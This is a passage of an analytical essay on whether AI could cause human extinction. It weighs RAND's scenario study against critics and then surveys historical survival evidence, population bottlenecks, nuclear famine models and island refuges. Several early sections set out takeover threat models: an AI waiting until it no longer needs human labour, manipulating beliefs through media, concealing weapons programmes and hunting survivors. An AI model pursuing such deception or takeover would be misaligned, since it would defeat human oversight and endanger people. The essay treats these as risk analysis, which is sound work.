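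AI's need for human maintainers is a real obstacle at present. In the pathogen scenario, the authors expected that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then stop working before it could hunt down the isolated survivors. This protects people only until machines can run power stations, mines and chip factories without human labour, and an AI that planned ahead could wait until then.

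The requirement that the AI intend extinction is more controversial. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic harm could occur without hostile intent, through a badly specified goal or a system that behaves unexpectedly in new conditions. In their view, a single action might start a process that continues without further involvement by AI.

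These positions are closer than they look. There is a strong case that RAND's three threats would require intent to cause extinction, since nobody would accidentally conceal a vast chemical programme or track down the last isolated villages. But other routes, such as waste heat from industrial growth, might not require it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they have no empirically validated path from such failures to a permanent outcome like extinction.

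People could also supply the intent to kill. According to the Los Angeles Times, many AI researchers worry less about an AI deciding to end humanity than about people using AI to wipe out their enemies. The RAND report also describes humans overseeing and carrying out a biological attack. An AI with human partners would not need robots or a goal of killing people, but someone or something would still have to reach the last survivors.

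### Time to respond

The RAND team also found that the threats would unfold slowly enough for people to respond. It would take time to produce enough gas to overheat the planet, or to find every isolated community after a pandemic.

A slow threat is easier to survive only if people notice it while they can still act. RAND has since run exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises built around a virus. Its proposals include better biological surveillance, early warning systems and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. If governments still need to build these capabilities, they cannot yet count on having enough warning.

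The deadline for responding also differs between threats. A community can isolate itself after a pandemic has begun elsewhere, as long as the infection has not reached it. People would have to stop producing the most persistent greenhouse gases early, because gas already in the air would stay there for centuries. If an AI had already taken control, a slow extinction method would give people more years of life but not necessarily any means of resisting.

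### Control before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND asked the wrong question, because those who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and disable enough of the resistance, to make people give up. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants. The country then surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless.

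At the same ratio, a world of 8 billion would surrender after about 1 million deaths, whereas killing everyone directly would take 8,000 times as many. The Observatory adds that an AI might need even less force, since it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media and pay people to do work it could not do itself. Once in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and at any pace.

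The ratio is only a rough guide because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing and Germany's threat to bomb other cities. The Dutch could expect most of their people to live if they surrendered. People who believed that an AI intended to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender, although an AI able to deceive them could hide its plans.

The occupation supports the Observatory in one respect, because the Germans and their collaborators could not have murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews without first controlling the country. But tens of thousands of Jews survived the five years of occupation, many of them in hiding, and Allied armies ended it in 1945. After a worldwide AI takeover, there might be no outside army to intervene, and the AI might be far better at finding people in hiding.

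The Observatory's argument therefore weakens RAND's reassurance about whether an AI could cause human extinction. Most of the obstacles RAND describes are things people do, such as guarding weapons, watching chemical plants and isolating themselves when disease spreads. People who had lost control might be unable to do any of them. But the argument gives no reason to think an AI would want to cause extinction. The Observatory says that extinction could follow "if desired", and an AI in secure control might not desire it.

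In the comments on the Observatory's reply, one reader defended RAND. He thought that losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity, and that the Observatory had changed the standard it was judging RAND by. In his view, RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone and was not trying to play down nuclear war. Someone on the Observatory's side replied that control does make killing easier, because whoever rules a population can turn some of its members against the rest, as in many genocides.

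RAND's study leaves out takeover, so it can only estimate how hard it would be to kill everyone while people are still free to resist. It cannot support a general claim that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, because a takeover might come first. The scope is still reasonable, since researchers may study extinction without studying takeover, and RAND has studied loss of control elsewhere. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for stronger safety cultures and for systems that are secure by design.

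### Known and unknown routes

The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It compares the study to trying to look inside the mind of something much smarter than the researchers and predict what it would do. Even if all three routes were impossible, that would not limit the danger from routes nobody has thought of.

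The commenter who defended RAND granted that people cannot reason as a superhuman entity would, but he argued that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools and that a critic should start by naming a strategy RAND had missed. Another reader also wanted a concrete example. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly argues in Scripps News that scientific claims about extinction should be specific enough for others to prove or disprove.

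Saying that an AI "will think of something" is not evidence. Intelligence does not remove limits on energy, materials and time, and someone who relies on unknown methods can explain away any failure to find one. But waste heat is a concrete route to extinction outside RAND's three, although it would require an AI that had already escaped human control. RAND's list is incomplete, so it cannot give an upper limit on the risk.

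RAND's account is more cautious than the Observatory suggests. The Observatory calls the main conclusion vastly overconfident. It quotes Vermeer's statement that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction, but omits his qualification that this was "not completely out of the realm of possibility". Vermeer ends by saying that it is not absurd to think AI could one day kill everyone.

### Whether to halt AI development

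Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development as a precaution. He thinks a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, and that they should not give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends measures that would help whatever the source of the danger: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Given these proposals, the Observatory is unfair to describe RAND's approach as "wait and see", though none of the measures would stop a dangerous AI from being built.

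In the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached the opposite conclusion. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the current course of AI development as unacceptably likely to lead to human extinction. It urges the United States to prepare for international agreements and to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities.

The scenario study cannot settle this disagreement because it estimates neither the probability of extinction nor the benefits of AI. Vermeer mentions forecasts that often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Faster medical progress might save more lives than that, but a pause of a few years would delay those benefits rather than prevent them. Vermeer's argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against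 a temporary pause.

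## The historical record of survival and extinction

Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, so natural hazards cannot have been very likely to kill everyone in any one year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to set an upper limit on the background extinction rate, the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes, including unidentified ones.

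If the chance of extinction each year is m, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − m)^200,000.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 1.6 million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | about 10% | 0.1% |

A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 is almost impossible to reconcile with the fossil record. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long, which is different from a 10% chance that the risk is that high. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

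This calculation may be biased because only surviving species can make it. Anyone who makes it will find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous its past was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer this worry with a model in which a species either develops science or dies out first. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and science arrives at random after a million years on average, almost every species dies out first. The few that develop science do so early, after about 1,000 years on average, because few species last much longer. Their scientists would find that their species had a short history, so a history of 200,000 years is still evidence of low risk. In this model, accounting for the worry raises the upper limits on yearly extinction risk by less than a factor of two, for example from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

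The reply fails if science cannot develop early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would find a history at least that long, so its length would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, noting that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe and western Asia. But making art is very different from dating fossils, so this is weak evidence about how early science could have begun.

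Other species provide a better check, because scientists would exist whether or not most of those species had survived. The paper's highest estimate for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. The median species of hominin (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Both figures are consistent with the limits.

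This evidence applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or become less dangerous. Asteroids and volcanoes qualify, but people have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and with advanced AI for far less. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate consistent with the fossil record. A deliberate attacker can also target survivors, which natural hazards do not do.

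### The Toba eruption

Mount Toba in Sumatra erupted about 74,000 years ago. It was probably the largest eruption since humans evolved, roughly a thousand times the size of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Some researchers proposed that it caused a volcanic winter that nearly wiped out humanity. If so, the eruption would be both a near miss and evidence of human resilience.

The evidence now points to much milder effects from Toba, at least in Africa. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, examined mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A dark layer forms there in the wetter months and a light one in the main dry season, when cool, windy weather stirs up nutrients and algae bloom. For about 260 years before the eruption, the light layers are faint or missing. Just above a 0.3-millimetre film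 of Toba ash is a much thicker light layer, a sign of cooling and drought, though it does not stand out from those of the following decades. The disturbance lasted less than two years. Park and colleagues estimate that the eruption cooled the region by at most about 0.5 °C and probably had no significant effect on people in Africa.

Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020) also found no break in settlement closer to the volcano. In *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, they report that people lived in northern India both before and after the eruption. The anthropologist John Hawks writes in *The so-called Toba bottleneck didn't happen* that Neanderthals, who lived in much colder places, show no obvious decline at the time.

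Some uncertainty remains about Toba's effects. Evidence from Lake Chala reveals little about places that thick ash buried, such as parts of India. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the archaeological evidence from South Africa cannot rule out a short, severe catastrophe followed by a quick recovery. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* argues that the eruption was one of about six over some 10,000 years, which would make it harder to identify the effects of any one eruption.

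If Toba's effects were mild, the eruption did not come close to wiping out humans, which is reassuring about volcanoes. But its survivors would then provide very little evidence that humans can withstand a global disaster, since those in eastern Africa would have lived through only a slightly cooler, drier year or two.

### A disputed bottleneck

A population bottleneck is a sharp fall in the number of individuals who breed. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that their ancestors went through one between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. They estimated that only about 1,280 individuals were breeding throughout those 117,000 years. The total population, which included children, would have been larger, but perhaps not much above the 5,000 that some forecasters treat as the line for extinction.

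Hu and colleagues used a new method called FitCoal. It starts from the site frequency spectrum, which counts how many genetic variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on. It then searches for a history of population sizes that would produce those counts. But very different histories can produce almost the same counts.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested whether this had led to an error in FitCoal's result. They used another program, mushi, to construct a history with only a mild decline but almost the same spectrum. When they ran FitCoal on that spectrum, it inferred a sharp bottleneck that was not in the history. Two other methods roughly recovered the history from genomes simulated under it. They also thought it odd that the original study had found the bottleneck only in African populations. All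 living people share the same ancestors from 900,000 years ago, so a real bottleneck should show up in everyone.

Two further studies raised doubts about the model. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, assumed that all human ancestors belonged to one freely mixing population and found that a history with the bottleneck fits the genetic data worse than one without it. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, found that the data fit better if two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 290,000 years ago. They also infer a bottleneck, but in only one of the two populations.

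The original team defended its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), running ten billion simulations to calculate the spectrum expected under a known history. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi was off by a factor of about 100. When the team simulated genomes from a population that had gone through the bottleneck, FitCoal detected the bottleneck but mushi did not. The team also reports no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

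This is a good reason to distrust mushi and to repeat Deng's test without it. But critics accuse FitCoal of finding bottlenecks that never happened, and its ability to find real ones doesn't rule that out. The reply also doesn't settle whether it was right to assume a single mixing population. Zhou and colleagues cite a gap in the African fossil record as independent support, but in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer found it surprising that there was no wider gap if the cause was a severe global change of climate. The bottleneck is possible but unproven.

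If the population bottleneck did happen, it supports the claim that a few thousand people can keep a species going for a very long time. It would not show that they usually can, because geneticists can study only populations that left descendants, not groups of the same size that died out.

### Plague and conquest

Better-documented disasters show who survived and what power the survivors kept. The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and probably killed a third to a half of the population within about five years. The plague spread unevenly, so many survivors never caught it, and others recovered. Isolation protected a few places.

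The survivors of the Black Death kept political control. In 1349, with the plague still spreading, the English government ordered labourers to work for their pre-plague wages. Parliament passed a similar law in 1351, and local justices enforced it. When King Alfonso XI of Castile died of plague in 1350, his son succeeded him. The disease killed people but left fields, tools and written records intact. It also struck rival kingdoms, so none of them could easily take over the rest. England probably needed more than two centuries to regain its earlier population, but it had a working government throughout.

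The Americas lost a much larger share of their people. Estimates of the population before 1492 vary widely, but many are around 50 or 60 million. By 1600 the population may have fallen by about 90%. Many of the deaths were from smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa, to which people in the Americas had no previous exposure. War, forced labour, hunger and displacement killed many more, and made the diseases deadlier by leaving too few people to fetch water or tend crops.

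Some Indigenous communities in the Americas survived because they were large enough to lose nine people in ten and still have thousands left. Others lived in mountains, forests or deserts that colonists reached late or did not want. Survivors of each epidemic were often immune to the next outbreak of the same disease. The Spanish also had a reason to keep people alive, because they wanted labour and tribute. More than 40 million Indigenous people live in the Americas today.

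Yet most of the survivors lost political control. Smallpox killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac in 1520, during the war with Spain. The Inca ruler Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, probably of a European disease, and his sons fought a civil war over the succession just before the Spanish arrived. Small foreign forces with many local allies then conquered both empires. The exceptions included the Maya kingdom at Nojpetén, which stayed independent until 1697, and the Mapuche, who held most of their land in southern Chile until the 1880s. Many other communities ran their own local affairs under colonial rule but had no say in the laws imposed on them.

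The size of the loss only partly explains why Europeans kept control after the Black Death and most Indigenous Americans lost it after 1492. The Americas also had newcomers who suffered far less from the diseases and wanted what the survivors owned. People are much more likely to lose power after a disaster if someone else is ready to take it. An AI takeover would by definition include such a rival, so in this respect it would resemble the conquest of the Americas more than the Black Death. The survival of many Indigenous Americans is therefore evidence against extinction but not against permanent disempowerment.

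Tasmania is a harder case, because British settlers there mostly wanted land for sheep and had little use for Aboriginal labour. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island in 1803. In 1830 the colonial government sent more than 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts across it in a line to drive them out of the settled districts. The operation was expensive and captured only two people. Over the next few years, a government agent persuaded most of the remaining people to move to a smaller island, where many died of disease. By 1847 only 47 were left there. Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today, largely as descendants of women who had lived with sealers on other islands. Hiding had protected people from the line of soldiers but not from persuasion, and those who escaped both did so partly by chance.

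### Large mammals after the spread of humans

Human history can show only how people coped with disasters and other people. Those who ask how a species fares when a more capable one becomes dominant usually look to the animals that humans displaced.

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, review the loss of large animals over roughly the last 50,000 years. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing at least a tonne, only 11 survived to the year 1000. Giant ground sloths, mammoths and several rhinoceros species disappeared, along with predators such as sabre-toothed cats. Very few mammals under 10 kg died out. No extinction in the previous 66 million years had a comparable bias towards large animals.

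Researchers have argued for two centuries about whether humans or climate change caused the late Quaternary megafauna extinctions. Svenning and colleagues give two main reasons to blame humans. The extinctions happened at different times in different regions, often after people arrived or became more numerous, and they were moderate in Africa and southern Asia but almost total in Australasia. One explanation for the regional difference in severity is that animals that had never met humans had not learned to fear them. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared losses country by country and found that they followed human history much more closely than climate. Jens-Christian Svenning worked on both papers, so they are not independent. Other researchers still think that a changing climate shrank some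 habitats and hunting killed off the animals left in them.

Body size matters mainly because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a population of 10,000 can grow by 2% a year and hunters kill 3%. The population would then shrink by about 1% a year. A hunter would see it fall by less than a quarter over 25 years, but it would die out after about 920 years. The hunters would have caused the extinction without intending to, and perhaps without noticing the decline.

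Hunters normally kill fewer animals of a species as it becomes scarce, which might save the last of them. But people who lived mainly on deer or plants could still kill the last giant animals whenever they came across them. This also weakens the argument that an AI would stop hunting human survivors once the effort exceeded the benefit, because its other activities could still kill them.

Several other traits affect the risk. A small range exposes every member of a species to the same local disaster, and a species with a specialised diet or habitat has no alternative if that food or habitat disappears. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that small brains, like large bodies, made extinction more likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that humans may be at lower natural risk than a typical mammal because of their wide range, large population and varied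 diet. But they note that long generations and large bodies are sometimes associated with higher risk, and humans have both. A person weighs about 60 kg, which is above the 45 kg threshold often used to define megafauna.

### Generalists, island species and great apes

Animals that live in many habitats and eat many foods have often done well under human dominance. Rats, crows and foxes thrive in cities. Coyotes spread across most of North America during the twentieth century, even though government hunters killed them in huge numbers. A female coyote commonly has about six pups a year, so the population quickly replaces its losses.

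Island species have done far worse. New Zealand's nine species of moa, large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people settling there around 1300. The moa had no experience of human hunters and nowhere else to live.

Great apes fall in between. Every species other than humans is endangered or critically endangered, and probably fewer than a million individuals are left in the wild. Few people wish them harm and many countries protect them by law, but farmers clear their forests, hunters kill them for meat and human diseases infect them. Writers on AI risk often use gorillas as an analogy. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their future depends more on what people decide than on anything gorillas do. These writers argue that humanity's future could similarly come to depend on the decisions of AI.

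Humans are much closer to coyotes than to moas or gorillas in range, numbers and diet. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise counts the wide range of environments where people live as one of humanity's advantages. But wide range and large numbers do not guarantee safety. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. Commercial hunters used the telegraph and railways to follow the flocks, and the pigeons reproduced slowly, as humans do, with each pair usually raising only one chick a year.

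The closest comparison may be with other human species, all of which are now extinct. Neanderthals lived from Spain to Siberia, hunted many kinds of animal and had brains as large as ours. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their territory. Small populations and a changing climate may have contributed, and some Neanderthals had children with modern humans. Still, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some hominin species to extinction.

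How bad humanity's odds look depends largely on which group we use for comparison. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, while natural rates would have caused about seven extinctions among the 29,400 species the study evaluated. Human dominance has therefore made extinction far more common, but 543 is still less than 2% of the number evaluated. Losses were 81% among the largest plant-eating mammals and 100% among other human species. No statistical rule determines which of these groups resembles humanity under a dominant AI.

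A deeper problem with the comparison to generalists is that they survive in habitat that people leave usable. Cities give rats food and shelter because they are built for people, who also need air, water and moderate temperatures. People also hold back when they fight rats, since flooding a city with poison would harm people too. They hold back less on islands with few people. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped poisoned bait across South Georgia, a large island in the South Atlantic, and its managers declared it free of rats after a final survey in 2018. Machines that needed neither food nor breathable air would have less reason to keep cities habitable, and could use methods that people would never use where they live.

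The analogy also leaves out advantages that people have over other animals. Unlike gorillas facing humans, people can design AI, study it and organise to resist it, at least while they still control its development. They might also shape what AI systems come to value.

Recent recoveries among large animals depend on human choices. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's grey wolves have increased by more than 1,800% since the 1960s and its bison by more than 16,000%, mainly because people became more willing to tolerate them. Mountain gorillas now number over 1,000, up from several hundred in the 1980s, thanks to guards and vets. A species that has lost all control over its habitat can still recover if the dominant species wants it to. But the wolves and gorillas did not secure that protection themselves, and they have no means of keeping it.

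## Refuges in models and natural experiments

People who plan for global catastrophes often propose islands or underground shelters as refuges. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, stress isolation and self-sufficiency. They add "surface independence", the ability to keep people alive without anything from the Earth's surface, which only a deep shelter or a settlement in space could offer.

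Self-sufficiency requires food, energy and the skills to keep producing both. A refuge also needs enough people, including women and men young enough to have children. Many isolated places lack one of these. A nuclear submarine has energy for years but food for only a few months. An Antarctic research station has skilled staff, but ships and aircraft bring its food and fuel.

The requirements can also conflict. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on how well different regions would withstand a loss of sunlight, a collapse of infrastructure or a pandemic, and found no place resilient to everything. Remoteness helps keep out a disease, for example, but makes it harder to replace a broken generator. Australia did well against the widest range of disasters, but it would still need continued trade. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*,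 Turchin and Green similarly think that islands protect against many diseases but remain exposed to tsunamis and bird-borne infections.

### How many people are enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest group that is likely to survive in the long run. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), Hanson assumes that 100 people living near each other would be enough, and notes that groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000. Estimates for mammals are often in the thousands.

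These figures differ partly because they measure different things. A group may be large enough to avoid severe inbreeding but still die out after two bad harvests. The number of people needed also depends on how long the group has to last and how confident we want to be that it will. In a simple simulation with birth and death rates like those of modern Sri Lanka, about 4,500 people were needed for a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. When occasional years of very high mortality were added, even 5,000 people had only about a 50% chance. But if the population could grow by 2% a year, about 500 people were enough, because the group would not stay small for long.

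Successful founders, like the survivors of an ancient bottleneck, are a biased sample. Rodriguez points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This shows that a small gene pool need not be fatal, though it has left their descendants with higher rates of several inherited diseases. But those 350 people could trade with the much larger populations around them, and the last people on Earth could not.

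The simulation also suggests that survivors are more likely to last in one group than in several. For small groups, the chance of lasting rose roughly linearly with group size. If that chance is the group's size divided by 10,000, up to a maximum of 100%, a single group of 5,000 has a 50% chance. Ten separate groups of 500 have a 5% chance each, so the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

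With 20,000 people, the answer changes. Suppose each place has a 30% chance of a local disaster that kills everyone there. A single group of 20,000 has a 70% chance of surviving, but if the people split into two groups of 10,000 in different places, there is a 91% chance that at least one group survives. Spreading out helps if each group is large enough to survive by itself.

### From collapse to extinction

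Rodriguez considers three catastrophes that cause civilization to collapse and asks whether extinction would follow within about a generation. The first kills 50% of people and leaves buildings and the climate intact, and she thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely. The second kills 90% and brings a nuclear winter, and she thinks extinction would be very unlikely. The third kills 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people, and she still thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

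Her argument relies on what she calls a grace period, in which survivors live on leftover food, fuel and medicine while they learn to farm and fish. Existing stocks are large enough to supply 800,000 people for at least 50 years, but most would spoil long before then. One reason to doubt this argument is that well-equipped European explorers often starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. If only a tenth of them could keep farming, that would be at least 100 million people.

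She also calculates how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose 8 million people survive in separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all n groups die out is 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table adds an invented 5% chance of a single event that kills every group.

| Groups | People in each | Chance of extinction if fates are independent | With a 5% chance of a shared cause |
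|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 100 | almost zero | 5% |
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% | 48% |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 92% | 93% |

The alarming figures in the bottom rows depend on the assumption that a group of 100,000 or a million people is as likely to die out as a group of 100, which Rodriguez finds implausible. The top rows are more informative. With hundreds of groups, independent misfortunes almost never kill everyone, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from something that affects every group at once. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation between the groups' fates would make her figures too low.

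Her conclusions are informed guesses. She spent only an hour or two on some of the questions, including whether survivors would fight each other, and she left out the possibility of a second catastrophe. Still, her central point is hard to dismiss for natural hazards, because a drought in one region does not cause an epidemic in another.

### The sizes of disasters

Hanson, an economist, takes a different approach and extrapolates from past disasters. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event larger than s is roughly:

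P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here k is a constant, and α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. For deaths in war, Hanson uses an α of 0.41. Each doubling in size then makes wars about 25% rarer, because 2^(−0.41) is about 0.75. But those wars kill twice as many people, so each doubling adds about 50% more expected deaths than the one before, and most of the expected deaths come from the largest wars. For terrorist attacks, with an α of 1.4, each doubling adds about 24% fewer expected deaths than the one before, so the largest attacks account for less of the total.

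No war has killed most of humanity, so Hanson has to guess how the curve continues. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, an event slightly worse than one that kills most people kills everyone, and the chance of this is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. If some people are much better protected than others, the chance of fewer than 100 survivors is 1 in 500,000. This 500-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption about how much people vary in their ability to survive.

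Refuges are worth building only in the second case, where disasters may leave close to the minimum number of survivors. Hanson suggests stocking them with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools, since 100 people could not run a factory. He thinks their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes earlier work by the same author that fitted 111 types of distribution to war deaths between 1816 and 2014 and found an astronomically low yearly chance of extinction. This extrapolation is doubtful because past wars provide little evidence about which distribution to trust at that extreme, and no distribution fitted to them can account for a new kind of attacker.

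### Famine after a nuclear war

Models of nuclear winter start with the soot that burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. A 2022 study simulated six nuclear wars, ranging from an India-Pakistan war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot to a war between Russia and the United States and its allies that produced 150 million. The researchers fed the simulated weather into models of crops and fisheries, then estimated how many people each country could feed in the second year, after its stored food had run out.

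In the largest war modelled, farmland would cool by up to about 15 °C and crop production would fall by around 90%. Of a population of 6.7 billion, about 360 million people would die in the attacks and 5.3 billion would have no food by the end of the second year, leaving roughly a billion with enough to eat. This is consistent with RAND's judgment that a nuclear war would leave survivors.

The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food, which matters a great deal in the middle of the range. With 47 million tonnes of soot and no trade, 2.5 billion people would go without food. But the world would produce enough for everyone if people shared it equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain they now feed to animals. Nobody expects them to manage this fully, but many of the deaths would depend on politics as well as on the weather.

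The models also leave out most ways farmers might adapt. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks at hardier crops for New Zealand, where estimates of lost production range from 8% to 61%. Cooling of 3 °C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days, and grain might not ripen at all in Southland, further south. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* considers foods that need little or no sunlight and finds that they could provide an adequate diet, but only if people had prepared and could expand production quickly. But the famine models also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would reduce harvests further.

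Researchers also disagree about how much soot a war would produce. A lower estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is about 30 million tonnes, with a range of 14 to 66 million. If that is right, the famine would be much less severe than in the worst case.

### Ranking the islands

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people. They wanted places that could keep a disease out and later rebuild a technological society, so they scored each country on its population, location, resources and society. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa's ark*, Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. The ranking left out how quickly each country could close its borders, which might matter more than anything it measured.

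Boyd and Wilson then did a similar exercise for loss of sunlight. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, they reduced each island nation's food production by the losses in a nuclear-winter model. Of 38 island nations, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day after the largest war modelled. The table gives their preliminary figures for five countries, and some of the figures changed slightly in the published version.

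| Country | Food produced now (kcal per person per day) | After the largest war | Energy produced as a share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 320% |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 76% |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 88% |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | 184% |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | 49% |

Australia could feed 85 million people besides its own population. Boyd and Wilson also ranked the leading islands on 13 factors, including energy, infrastructure, social cohesion and military spending, and Australia again came first. But they averaged the ranks, so the share of people who use the internet counted as much as the food supply.

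Boyd and Wilson's closer look at New Zealand is less encouraging. The country has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel. Trucks carry nearly all its food, and only 1.2% of its vehicles are electric. It also depends on imported tyres, lubricants, electronics and many spare parts. New Zealand could grow enough food for everyone and still fail to harvest it or get it to the cities. Boyd and Wilson think the country might end up with something like eighteenth-century farming.

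That would be a disaster for a society that wants to keep its hospitals and universities, but people in the eighteenth century survived in far greater numbers than any estimate of the minimum viable population. The rankings mostly measure whether an advanced society could continue, a much harder test than whether anyone would survive. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have little industry to lose, and many of their people already grow most of what they eat.

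### Islands that kept disease out

The 1918 influenza pandemic provides an unusually clear comparison between Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed, and American Samoa, which the United States governed. The two were neighbouring island groups whose people had much the same language and way of life. In November, officials in Western Samoa let sick passengers land from the steamship *Talune*, which had come from Auckland. About 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. The governor of American Samoa, who had heard about the pandemic by radio, quarantined arriving ships, and villagers watched the coast to stop boats from Western Samoa. Nobody in American Samoa died of the disease.

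American Samoa succeeded because it received a warning and closed its border. Outside supplies mattered much less, because most people grew or caught their own food. The warning and the closure depended on a radio, an official who believed what he heard and people willing to guard the beaches. New Zealand gave Western Samoa's officials no adequate warning.

A century later, several Pacific countries kept COVID-19 out for about two years or longer. They had more warning this time, and many closed their borders by late March 2020, before they had any cases. The Marshall Islands had no outbreak until August 2022, by which time most adults had been vaccinated. When the virus did spread, it killed far fewer people than it might have in 2020.

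These countries relied heavily on the outside world while their borders were closed. Cargo ships still brought fuel, food and medicine, and the vaccines came from abroad. This reliance risked letting the virus in. After a volcanic eruption and tsunami struck Tonga in January 2022, other countries sent aid. Within weeks, the virus had infected workers at the port where relief supplies were arriving, and it spread from there.

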